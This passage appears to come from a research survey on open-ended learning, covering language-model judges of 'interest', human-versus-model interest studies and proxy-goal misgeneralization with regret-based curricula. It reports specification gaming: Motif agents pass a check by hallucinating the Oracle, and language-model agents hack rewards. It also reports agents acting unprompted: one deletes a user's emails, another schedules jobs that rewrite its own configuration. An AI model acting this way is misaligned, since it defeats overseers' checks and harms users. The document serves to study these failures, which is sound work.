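Systems can generate training environments for language-model agents without judging whether those environments are interesting. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues describe three ways such environments change as agents improve. Some systems adjust a neural network that simulates the environment, some match the difficulty of tasks to the agent, and others add more varied scenarios or entirely new structures. Adjusting difficulty requires only a record of successes and failures. A system could use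 a judge of interest to add variety, but it can also simply generate more scenarios. DiCode, for example, judged only difficulty.

### When the judge becomes a target

Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own judge too. They predict that if someone fine-tuned a task generator to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting, the judge might eventually stop being a good indicator of interest. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one boring task in twenty. A generator that isn't trained on the judge's verdicts will get a few such tasks through by luck, but one rewarded for approval can learn what those tasks have in common and produce more of them. The same judge would then be wrong much more often.

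OMNI and OMNI-EPIC put little pressure of this kind on their judges because they don't train the generator. OMNI-EPIC does show its generator earlier tasks that passed, so one mistaken approval could lead to more, but nothing rewards the generator for finding tasks that the judge wrongly approves. Motif and SENSEI are a harder test because their agents train directly on a model's preferences.

Motif's most striking failure was a different problem, in which agents passed the game's success check without doing the task. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the game's reward for finding the Oracle passed this check about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first floor. They waited for a monster called a yellow mold, then killed and ate it, which made them hallucinate. They then approached another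 monster without attacking it until they hallucinated that it was the Oracle, and the check counted this as finding him.

The agents had exploited a check written by people, not the reward based on Llama 2's preferences. They had learned from Motif's reward to survive long enough to use the trick, and the game's reward made it worthwhile. Agents trained on the game's reward alone never found it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because combining rewards that separately lead to acceptable behaviour produced unwanted behaviour. When the researchers changed the check so that hallucinations didn't count, Motif's agents still found the Oracle, though less often.

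Two other failures do involve the model-derived reward. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the message count, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to use weapons and armour. Llama 2 had favoured the messages this produced, which makes sense in NetHack, but the agent had no action for using these objects in this version of the game. In SENSEI's key-and-chest game, agents trained on interest alone often brought the key to the chest and then hovered beside it. GPT-4 rated this as interesting, and opening the chest would have ended the game and the reward. One of OMNI-EPIC's cube tasks similarly rewarded waiting.

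The agent didn't find a scene that fooled the model in either case. Standing at a chest with the right key is a promising moment, but the agent could collect a reward for it again and again. These results show that a reasonable preference can make a bad reward. Zhang and colleagues predict that a judge's verdicts will become less accurate under pressure, but these results don't show that, and none of the experiments trained a task generator against its judge.

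Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. It would start with a model that has already learned about human interests from text, have people evaluate its judgments, and fine-tune it on their answers as often as necessary. The idea follows reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of behaviour that they can recognize but can't easily define, such as a good backflip. The model would learn from a sample of human judgments, so people wouldn't need to judge every task. This matters because people tired quickly in earlier experiments with interactive evolution. The proposal remains untested, so it is unknown how often the model would need new feedback.

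Sancaktar and colleagues suggest a cheaper update, in which GPT-4 would judge new images from SENSEI's own exploration. This would help with situations missing from the original data, but GPT-4's judgments of the new images would have the same biases. Human feedback could correct some of those biases, but only by moving the judgments closer to what people find interesting.

### Control and creativity

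The concern about open-ended systems is older than the use of language models to guide them. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that the freedom that makes open-ended search creative also makes its results hard to control. They compare two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it makes discoveries quickly, including dangerous ones. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which limits the danger but slows progress. They don't claim to know the best balance between freedom and control.

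They distinguish three things that can differ. The ideal objective is what the designers want, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm selects for, and the agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the objective, such as accuracy for a classifier. In open-ended search, it is more like a guess about what will lead to something good. For example, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and intelligence was one of many results.

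If designers want agents with useful and varied skills, selecting tasks that people would find interesting is probably closer to that aim than rewarding novelty alone. It brings the explicit incentives closer to the ideal objective. But an agent can still learn a proxy goal, so that its own incentives differ from the explicit ones. Choosing better tasks helps with this problem only if those tasks happen to expose the proxy.

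Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that a gap between explicit and agent incentives can be good. People care about justice, love and creativity, and much of what we value would disappear if we cared only about reproduction. They contrast this with the usual aim in AI safety, which is to match an AI's goals to ours as closely as possible. But we judge the outcome of evolution by the values it gave us, so we are likely to approve of it. The designers of an open-ended system would be in evolution's position, and they have no similar reason to expect to like what their agents come to want.

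Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI but accept that it carries risks, including goal misgeneralization and specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not the intent. They think the danger is greater when a system can act on its discoveries immediately. Since open-ended search is an aggressive form of exploration, they hope existing safeguards for exploration, such as penalties for large side effects, will apply to it too.

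Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, are less optimistic that existing safety methods will be enough. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition of novelty, they point out, a system's later artifacts become harder for an observer to predict. They define the estimated risk of a future artifact A as

R(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

where h(A) is the harm it causes and Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t. One artifact may fall below an acceptable level of risk while a later one exceeds it, so approving a system once doesn't guarantee that it will remain safe.

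Unpredictability doesn't by itself make a system unsafe. Someone may not know which maze a generator will build next and still be sure that it will be a harmless maze in a simulator. Sheth and colleagues recognize that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment, which also requires some measure of human values. Their argument is strongest for systems that act in the real world, where the range of possible harms isn't fixed in advance.

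Their examples come from such systems, though not from fully open-ended ones. In one reported incident, an agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails without asking first. It had lost the instruction to ask when its memory filled up and the software condensed the contents. In another incident, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the changed behaviour only two weeks later. The first incident is mainly a memory failure and offers little evidence about the pursuit of novelty. The second is closer to what Sheth and colleagues fear, because the agent altered its own instructions.

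They also warn that guidance can go out of date as agents and environments change. OMNI's rule against numerical repeats may be an example, since it did no harm when tasks involved ten pieces of wood but might if they involved 64.

Language models may make open-ended search easier to steer, because designers can change a prompt instead of inventing a new formula. Lu and colleagues suggest that IGE's prompts could direct exploration away from unsafe behaviour and have the model explain its choices. Motif offers some evidence that prompts can steer agents. When Klissarov and colleagues told Llama 2 to prefer agents that collect gold, the resulting agents collected 106% more of it, and a prompt favouring combat led to 150% more kills. The combat prompt also unintentionally increased the reward for attacking the agent's own pet.

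Small changes in wording can matter just as much. Klissarov and colleagues reworded Motif's default prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning, and trained new agents on the Oracle task. Agents trained with the original wording learned the hallucination trick, while those trained with the new wording went down into the dungeon to look for the Oracle.

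## How closely model judgments of interest match human ones

OMNI and its successors depend on the claim that a model trained on human text has learned what people find interesting. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3's judgments with a hand-made oracle, not with people's ratings, so their result doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Psychologists studied interest long before language models existed, and several recent studies directly compare models' judgments of interest with people's.

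### What makes something interesting to a person

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne showed in the 1960s that people and animals spend much of their time exploring out of curiosity. According to *Intrinsic Motivation Driven Intuitive Physics Learning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), he theorized that novelty and complexity trigger curiosity. Novelty and complexity can't be the whole explanation, because television static is always new and very complex, yet nobody watches it for long. Berlyne also thought that interest requires "disorientation" with a "promise of success", according to *The stream of experience when watching artistic movies*, meaning that a person has to be a little confused but expect to work things out.

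Paul Silvia, another psychologist, developed a similar idea in terms of appraisals, the quick and often unconscious evaluations that determine which emotion a person feels. In his account, people find something interesting if it seems new or complex and they also feel able to understand it, a feeling psychologists call "coping potential". Evidence from reading supports this account. In *Feedback beyond accuracy*, readers rated articles for novelty, complexity and comprehensibility, and each rating helped to explain how interesting they found them.

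Both of Silvia's appraisals depend on what a person already knows. A proof that fascinates a first-year student may be routine for a professor and incomprehensible to a ten-year-old. Personality also affects interest. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits* describes an experiment with 18 works of visual art in which the link between novelty and interest varied with people's openness and intellectual curiosity.

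In OMNI, a language model has to estimate which tasks would be interesting for an agent that has learned only a few. This is hard because the model learned about interest from people with a lifetime of experience. A person finds "collect three pieces of wood" dull after "collect one" because they understand counting and know that the same action works again. A newly trained agent may not have learned either. OMNI's prompt lists the tasks the agent does well, but it can't convey how narrowly the agent learned them.

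In *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type of interest*, Dukes, Audrin and colleagues (2024) tested whether Silvia's two appraisals, novelty and coping potential, are enough to predict interest. In one study, 66 people read ten passages from a popular book about relationships. Both appraisals helped to predict interest, but the coefficient for novelty was negative, so either more novel passages were less interesting or the scale was reversed. The prediction improved when the researchers added pleasantness, relevance to the reader's goals and conflict with social norms, but coping potential then no longer made a clear difference.

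They also surveyed 200 people leaving cinemas and 189 leaving ice hockey matches. With all five appraisals in the model, relevance to personal goals predicted interest in both groups, but novelty did not predict it in either. Each person rated everything at once, so someone who enjoyed a match may have given it higher scores on every question. Still, Dukes and colleagues conclude that Silvia's account works for simple stimuli and that everyday interest may come in several types.

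A simulated robot has no personal goals that could make a task relevant to it, so a judge that draws on human interest has to use people's goals instead. OMNI-EPIC does this explicitly, with a prompt for tasks that are "useful according to humans".

### Can a formula predict human interest?

A language model would be unnecessary if a simple formula predicted what people find interesting. In *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, Martinez, Binder and colleagues (2023) tested several such formulas. They recruited 1,800 people online to watch short simulated videos of objects rolling, falling, colliding or draping over one another, and to rate how interesting each was from 1 to 5. The average ratings from two halves of the group had a correlation of 0.935, so there was a stable pattern to predict.

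The best single predictor of people's ratings was prediction error, the basis of the curiosity rewards that led agents to watch noisy televisions. A neural network predicted how the objects would move, and people tended to prefer the videos where its predictions were most wrong. But the correlation was only 0.36, so prediction error accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings. Learning progress was a worse predictor, and its correlation with ratings switched between positive and negative as the network trained.

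Simple features of the scenes, such as the objects' speeds and positions, together reached a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings. They predicted ratings poorly for falling objects and draped cloth, because a feature linked to high interest in one kind of scene was often linked to low interest in another. Of the features added to prediction error, the number of collisions helped most. People apparently enjoy watching things crash into each other, whether or not they learn anything. A judge that had learned human taste accurately would favor collisions too, and OMNI-EPIC's prompts do count being fun to watch as a reason to accept a task.

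Ratings of videos may not reflect what people do when they can act for themselves. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 and over play Crafter, the game from OMNI's first experiment, for up to 20 minutes. The players saw no score and received no goals. The researchers then calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy measures the variety of situations the player reached,

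H = −Σ p(s) log p(s),

where p(s) is the share of time spent in situation s. Information gain rewards trying an action in a situation where the player has rarely tried it. Empowerment measures how much the player's choice of action affects what happens next,

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s),

where I is the mutual information between the action A and the next situation S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If four actions reliably lead to four different outcomes, empowerment is two bits, and if they all lead to the same outcome it is zero.

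Players with high entropy and empowerment also completed more of the game's achievements, such as building a table or a tool. Information gain had no such relationship with achievements, possibly because a player can score highly on it by trying many actions that do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a good guide early in exploration, and that control may be a better one later.

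Part of this correlation comes from the definition of a situation, which includes the player's inventory, so making a new tool counts as an achievement and also creates new situations. More than half of the adults and three quarters of the children had already played Minecraft, so many of them knew roughly what was worth trying. The study therefore shows what successful exploration looks like, but not which motive produced it.

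Empowerment offers a reason why a change in quantity is usually boring but sometimes isn't. An extra piece of wood gives the player no new options unless it brings the total to the amount needed to build something.

### Agreement with average ratings

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) made one of the most direct comparisons between people's and language models' judgments of interest. They asked 63 people with college-level mathematics experience to think about competition problems for at least a minute each, then rate their interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The 18 problems included eight from American school competitions, a rewritten version of each, and two controls. Twelve language models rated the same problems, up to 20 times each.

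The models' average ratings tracked the human averages well, with a squared correlation (R²) between 0.48 and 0.78 depending on the model. For comparison, the averages of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half with an R² of 0.72. The best models could exceed this because the researchers compared the models with the average of the whole group, which is less noisy than the average of half of it.

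This is the best evidence so far that language models have learned something general about human interest, because the models had to rate whole problems rather than follow an example about numbers. But there were only 18 problems, and one of the controls was "What is 28 + 13?" If the calculation included the controls, recognizing that simple addition is dull would have raised every model's score.

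The models also barely distinguished interest from difficulty. Within a single person's ratings, the R² between the two averaged 0.47, while for reasoning models it was 0.9 or higher. Random variation in individual ratings probably accounts for some of this gap. Confusing interest with difficulty would do limited harm in OMNI, which uses learning progress to screen out tasks that are too hard. In OMNI-EPIC, which relies on language models to judge both interest and difficulty, the same confusion could lead the robot to train on tasks it can't learn.

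Some of the rewritten problems differed from the originals only in the size of the numbers, much like the repeats in Crafter. But each participant saw either the original or the rewritten version, never both, so the ratings show how interesting a problem is by itself. OMNI instead relies on a model's judgment of how interesting a task remains after similar ones have been solved, and none of these studies measured how well people and models agree on that.

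Mishra and colleagues also had three of the models write problems and asked 30 new participants to rate the valid ones. The participants found them reasonably interesting, with average ratings of about 59 to 63 for the three models. But the language models were much worse at predicting these ratings. The best correlation was 0.34, which was not statistically significant, whereas the best model's R² of 0.78 on the original problems corresponds to a correlation of 0.88. The models that agreed most with people on the original problems did not agree most on the new ones.

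That result matters for OMNI-EPIC, where one language model judges tasks that another wrote. With so few ratings, the correlation is uncertain. The generated problems may also have been too similar in quality to rank, since all of them came from requests for an interesting problem. Even so, high agreement on human-written problems doesn't guarantee high agreement on generated tasks.

Agreement was also low on expert material. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they felt strongly about. *TASTE* estimates that people agree on 77% of the 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40%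 and 60% about 95% of the time, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. However, the researchers were judging which proposal was better, which may not be the more interesting one.

### Disagreement between people

An average hides whether people agree. If half of a group rates a problem 20 and the other half rates it 80, a model that answers 50 every time matches the average perfectly but describes nobody. Mishra and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of ratings, using the Wasserstein distance:

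W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

Here F(x) is the share of people who gave a rating of x or lower, and G(x) is the corresponding share of the model's answers. The result is how many points, on average, the model's ratings would have to move to match the human distribution. It is 30 in the example with 20 and 80.

Two random halves of the human ratings differed by 9.5 points on average. Most models differed from the human ratings by 16 to 22 points, with GPT-5 at 21.2 and o3 at 21.9. Only Mistral 7B, a small model, came close, at 12.4. The models' reasons also lacked variety. When 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much qualities such as simplicity and elegance matter to them, their answers covered the whole scale. Most models gave only one or two different answers for each quality, even over 50 attempts.

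Mixing different models brought their ratings closer to human ones. Ratings pooled from o3 and three Mistral models were 9.1 points from the human distribution, as close as the two halves of the human group were to each other. Mishra and colleagues found this combination by trying every possible subset of the twelve models, which risks picking one that fits by luck. But the distance stayed at about 9.1 when they chose the subset on some problems and tested it on others. Pooling similar models, such as GPT-5 and o3, didn't have the same effect, and that pair was still 20.6 points away.

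OMNI uses a single model's yes-or-no judgment, so it can't represent disagreement among people. If only a third of people would find a task interesting, a judge that follows the majority will reject it. Over thousands of tasks, the system would never train on anything that only a minority finds interesting, even though the judge matched the majority in every case. OMNI-EPIC's looser criteria reduce this risk, since a task needs to meet only one of them.

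Predicting what a particular person finds interesting is harder still. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) used GPT-4 to write research ideas tailored to individual scientists. They asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate ideas for collaborations with an unnamed colleague. The leaders gave 4,451 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The most common rating was 1, and about a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5.

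Gu and Krenn then had GPT-4o compare pairs of ideas and predict which would interest the scientist more, based on information such as the titles of the scientist's recent papers. The resulting ranking placed a highly rated idea above a lower-rated one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small neural network reached 63% without seeing the ideas. It used only statistics about the concepts each idea combined, such as how often papers mention them, although it had the advantage of training on other ratings from the survey.

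GPT-4o did better than the older GPT-3.5, which reached 60%, so current models may well do better still. There is also a limit to how well anyone can predict one person's rating, and the study can't show where it lies because only one person rated each idea. A list of recent papers gives only a rough picture of what a scientist knows and wants.

### Where following a model's interests leads

A model can agree with people about individual items and still lead a search somewhere dull, because each choice affects what comes next. Picbreeder, an image-making website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, provides a record of human choices to compare against. It showed users a set of images, each produced by a small neural network that turns a pixel's position into a colour. Users picked the ones they liked, saw random mutations of them, and could publish the results for others to build on. By following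 what looked interesting, without any overall goal, they arrived at pictures of faces, insects and cars. Evolutionary searches that aim directly at one of these pictures tend to fail.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which takes both images and text as input. In each session, the model started from a published image or a random set of images, made selections for 20 generations and then published one image. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran every setup six times.

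The researchers varied three factors that might explain why people explore well. They changed the model's memory by limiting how many of its earlier steps in a session it could see, and added randomness by replacing some of its choices with random ones. They also used prompts to give the model up to 1,000 different personalities, imitating a crowd of users with different tastes.

The table compares some of these versions with the human archive. "Recognizable objects" measures how closely the images match the names of 1,824 common things. One variety score measures how much the images differ from each other, and the other measures how much their captions differ. Higher is better in each column.

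| Who made the choices | Recognizable objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini, seeing one earlier step | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Gemini, seeing ten earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Gemini, a quarter of choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
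| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

In the standard version, where Gemini could see one earlier step, it produced images almost as recognizable as people's but hardly more varied than those chosen at random. Its archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone. Without memory it published even more duplicates, and with ten earlier steps in view it filled several archives with soda cans. When it could see the whole session and was also told to explain how each published image was new, variety recovered, but only to about the level of the standard version.

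Gemini also kept building on the same few images. An archive's family tree is well balanced if many different images have descendants, and the trees in the standard version were much less balanced than the human one. Making more of the choices random did little to change this. People also took larger steps, with one human line of descent going from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A comparable line by Gemini went from an abstract bird to a car seat, but then stayed with car parts, moving to a dashboard, a hood ornament and finally a car.

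Adding personalities brought variety closest to the human level, which fits the finding that a mixture of models matches human ratings better than a single model. But 10 to 20% of the images in these archives were noisy grey patterns that depict nothing. Captions for such patterns can differ widely, which probably raised the caption score above the human one. OMNI-EPIC's diversity score also depends on text embeddings, so nonsense could inflate it as well.

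The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini, because thousands of people probably used Picbreeder and they could stop whenever they liked. Earle and colleagues also let Gemini follow its own preferences, whereas OMNI-EPIC explicitly asks for novelty and compares each task with similar ones in its archive, which should catch many near-copies. A more capable model won't necessarily fix the remaining problems, since the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and got stuck more on refining particular images.

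Research ideas show the same contrast between single items and whole collections. Gu and Krenn had six group leaders rate ideas without knowing who wrote them. Ideas from PhD students averaged 2.47, from GPT-4 2.50 and from GPT-5.2 2.58, which are statistically indistinguishable. The students had ten minutes per idea and no internet access. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared large sets of model ideas with published papers and found that the models' ideas clustered around a few kinds of opportunity and covered a narrower range.

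In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did far worse on concrete approaches. The test is imperfect because a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

### Interesting experiments and useful ones

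Current models do much better when the problem is fixed and they only have to choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its benchmark doesn't test picking problems. The benchmark has eight machine-learning tasks, each with a score to improve and a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The model decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent runs them.

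Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

These results measure usefulness, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An experiment is useful if it leads to a better benchmark score. Interest can't be checked this way, and more useful ideas can even be less interesting. In Gu and Krenn's survey, ideas built on frequently cited concepts had a higher predicted impact but interested the scientists less.

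The benchmark also suggests that a model does better with a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. An open-ended system has no overall score, which is why it needs a judge of interest.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the human solutions. Most of the human solutions combined known methods, so success on these tasks didn't require an original idea, but it sometimes required repeating an experiment. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely reran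 an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck. A filter for interesting novelty would reject an identical second run, even though that run can show whether the first result was real.

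## Which training situations break a proxy goal

A mouse that has learned to run to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese will keep doing so unless it loses reward as a result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how often this has to happen in training, and test whether a regret-based curriculum can make better use of the few levels where it does.

### Levels that separate two goals

Write U(π, θ) for the return that policy π can expect in level θ under the true goal, and Ũ(π, θ) for its return under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

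argmax Ũ(π, θ) ⊆ argmax U(π, θ).

When the cheese is in the corner of a maze, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training in that maze can't penalize a mouse for heading to the corner.

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy π that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal:

U(π, θ) < max U(π′, θ) − C.

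The constant C sets how much reward the mouse has to lose by making the mistake. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, the mouse can go to the corner, stay there and get nothing.

Moving the cheese doesn't always make a level distinguishing. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets zero reward, whichever goal it pursues. The definition also requires only that some policy pursuing the proxy does badly, so a particular mouse may still pass the cheese on its way to the corner and get the reward, and training then doesn't correct it.

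### How a proxy goal survives ordinary training

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent rarely encounters the levels that would correct it until training is over.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops short of the best policy. Suppose returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on the true goal.

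The proof compares a mouse that always runs to the corner with one that always runs to the cheese. The two do equally well in the non-distinguishing mazes. In the others, the corner mouse can lose at most 1, and these make up only a share α of the total. Its average return in training is therefore

U(corner mouse) ≥ U(cheese mouse) − α ≥ U(cheese mouse) − ε,

which is good enough for training to stop there. If α is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, the corner mouse loses at most 0.001 in training. But if every maze in deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.5, it loses more than 0.5 there.

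The theorem shows that ordinary training allows this outcome, but not that it is likely. The cheese mouse also performs well enough in training, and which one emerges depends on what the agent learns more easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma, with the same limitation, for training environments that are ambiguous between two goals. The theorem also shows that no single value of α is safe in every case, because safety depends on how α compares with ε, and ε depends on how long and how well the agent trains.

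### Why minimizing the worst regret helps

The alternative is to look for a policy whose regret is small even in the levels that suit it least. This can be set up as a game between the agent and an adversary, a program that picks whatever levels give the agent the most regret. The agent's objective is

min over π of max over Λ of Regret(π, Λ),

where Λ is any distribution of levels. The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that every policy within ε of this minimum also gets within ε of the best possible return in deployment. This holds for any mix of levels in the space the adversary can choose from, and α plays no part in it.

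The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can take the shortest path to the cheese in every maze, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in any maze, including those in deployment. The corner mouse doesn't qualify, because the adversary would move the cheese away from the corner and make the mouse's regret large.

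Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimum worst-case regret. A training method that protects against every change of levels must therefore produce a policy with worst-case regret this low, though it doesn't have to use regret to do so.

The proof is short because it assumes an adversary that always finds the levels with the highest regret. In practice, finding those levels becomes the hard part, rather than learning the right goal. If the adversary can miss the highest regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. An adversary that never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner could have an η close to 1, which would make the guarantee useless.

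The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't tell which level it is in, as in Beukman and colleagues' two T-shaped mazes. The agent has to guess which maze it is in, which keeps its worst-case regret above anything an ordinary maze can produce. A mouse could therefore fail every ordinary maze, perhaps because it is pursuing a proxy goal, and still minimize its worst-case regret.

Beukman and colleagues propose solving this by optimizing in rounds. After the first round, their algorithm holds the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise in the highest-regret levels. It then minimizes the worst regret over the remaining levels, and repeats the process until it has covered every level. In their experiments, agents trained this way kept learning after standard regret-based training had stalled.

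Looking for levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, doesn't work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the mouse-and-cheese mazes, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the adversary's collection. The resulting agents couldn't even solve mazes with the cheese in the corner.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three 13-by-13 grid worlds, with new random walls in every level. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly how large α had to be before domain randomization produced the intended goal.

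| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

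Agents trained on fewer distinguishing levels still did well in ordinary levels, and they competently pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones. Their low scores therefore came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from a lack of skill.

The researchers compared domain randomization with two methods that approximate the adversary. The first is a version of prioritized level replay (PLR). It generates levels from the same source as domain randomization, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on stored levels, and PLR updates their regret estimates during training. If a mouse runs past the cheese in one maze out of a thousand, PLR can keep that maze and train the mouse on it repeatedly. But PLR can only replay levels that the generator has produced.

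The second method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), also makes small random changes to levels the agent has just trained on and keeps the new versions if regret is high. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting position, but couldn't move the cheese. These edits therefore couldn't create the first distinguishing level, but they could produce many variations of one the generator had found.

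Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires knowing the best possible return in a level. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true maximum by solving each level with a separate algorithm.

In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization failed to produce the intended goal at α = 1%, but every regret-based method succeeded, and some also succeeded at lower values of α. As the theory predicts, the regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels at a much higher rate than the generator produced them.

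ACCEL with the exact maximum was the most robust combination and worked in all three worlds at every α above zero. At the lowest of these values, the published settings imply that the generator produced about 1.6 million levels in each cheese world, of which about 16 were distinguishing. A few distinguishing levels can therefore be enough if the curriculum detects them and produces more.

Regret-based runs took about twice as long on the same hardware, because the methods also had to try out levels they didn't train on. Extra time alone doesn't explain their advantage, though. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended domain randomization from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish, which fits the theorem, since more training should reduce ε. At lower values of α, agents trained with domain randomization still did worse than most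 regret-based agents did after 200 million steps.

In the main experiments in this world, the mouse's input contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish an easier goal to learn. When each position appeared once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low values of α. Repeating the dish's position made domain randomization much less robust but barely affected the regret-based methods.

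At α = 0, the generator never produces a level that distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one, and neither PLR nor standard ACCEL can learn the intended goal. A version of ACCEL whose edits could place the cheese anywhere did learn it. The researchers didn't have to specify that the corner was a proxy, but they did have to let the edits move the cheese.

None of this made the agents completely reliable. The researchers tested individual agents in 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese on a different square. Some agents reached the cheese on most squares but missed it on a few.

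### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate uses the agent's best past result in place of the best possible one. If an agent has never done well in a level, the estimated regret is low even if another policy would do much better.

The distinguishing levels have ten keys but only three chests, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. Because the adversary had only low past results to compare against, it underestimated regret in the levels that would have corrected the agent. This error apparently hurt ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL also produced variations of the wrong levels.

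The problem disappeared when the researchers used the exact maximum, which they found by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each level. Nobody can do this for a task like tidying a kitchen. Current methods therefore fall far short of the theorem's guarantee in complicated environments, where an agent that hoards keys may never find evidence that it could do better.

### The reward has to be right in unusual levels

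Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, although they acknowledge that this may fail in practice. This assumption is demanding because these levels are rare and designers are less likely to have checked the reward there. In OMNI-EPIC's faulty cube task, for example, more varied levels would not have taught the robot to push the cube.

A regret-based curriculum could make such an error worse. It would select levels in which the agent earns less than the highest possible reward and train the agent to collect the missing reward, even if the designers never meant to give it.

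A wrong reward can be hard to correct for without changing the reward itself. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of grid worlds in which the visible reward differed from a hidden safety objective. The models earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden objective. Neither prompting them to explore nor giving them more precise credit for individual actions solved the problem.

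A correct reward doesn't help either if the agent only encounters it after training. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that was supposed to visit spheres in a certain order but had learned to follow a red companion. When the companion visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

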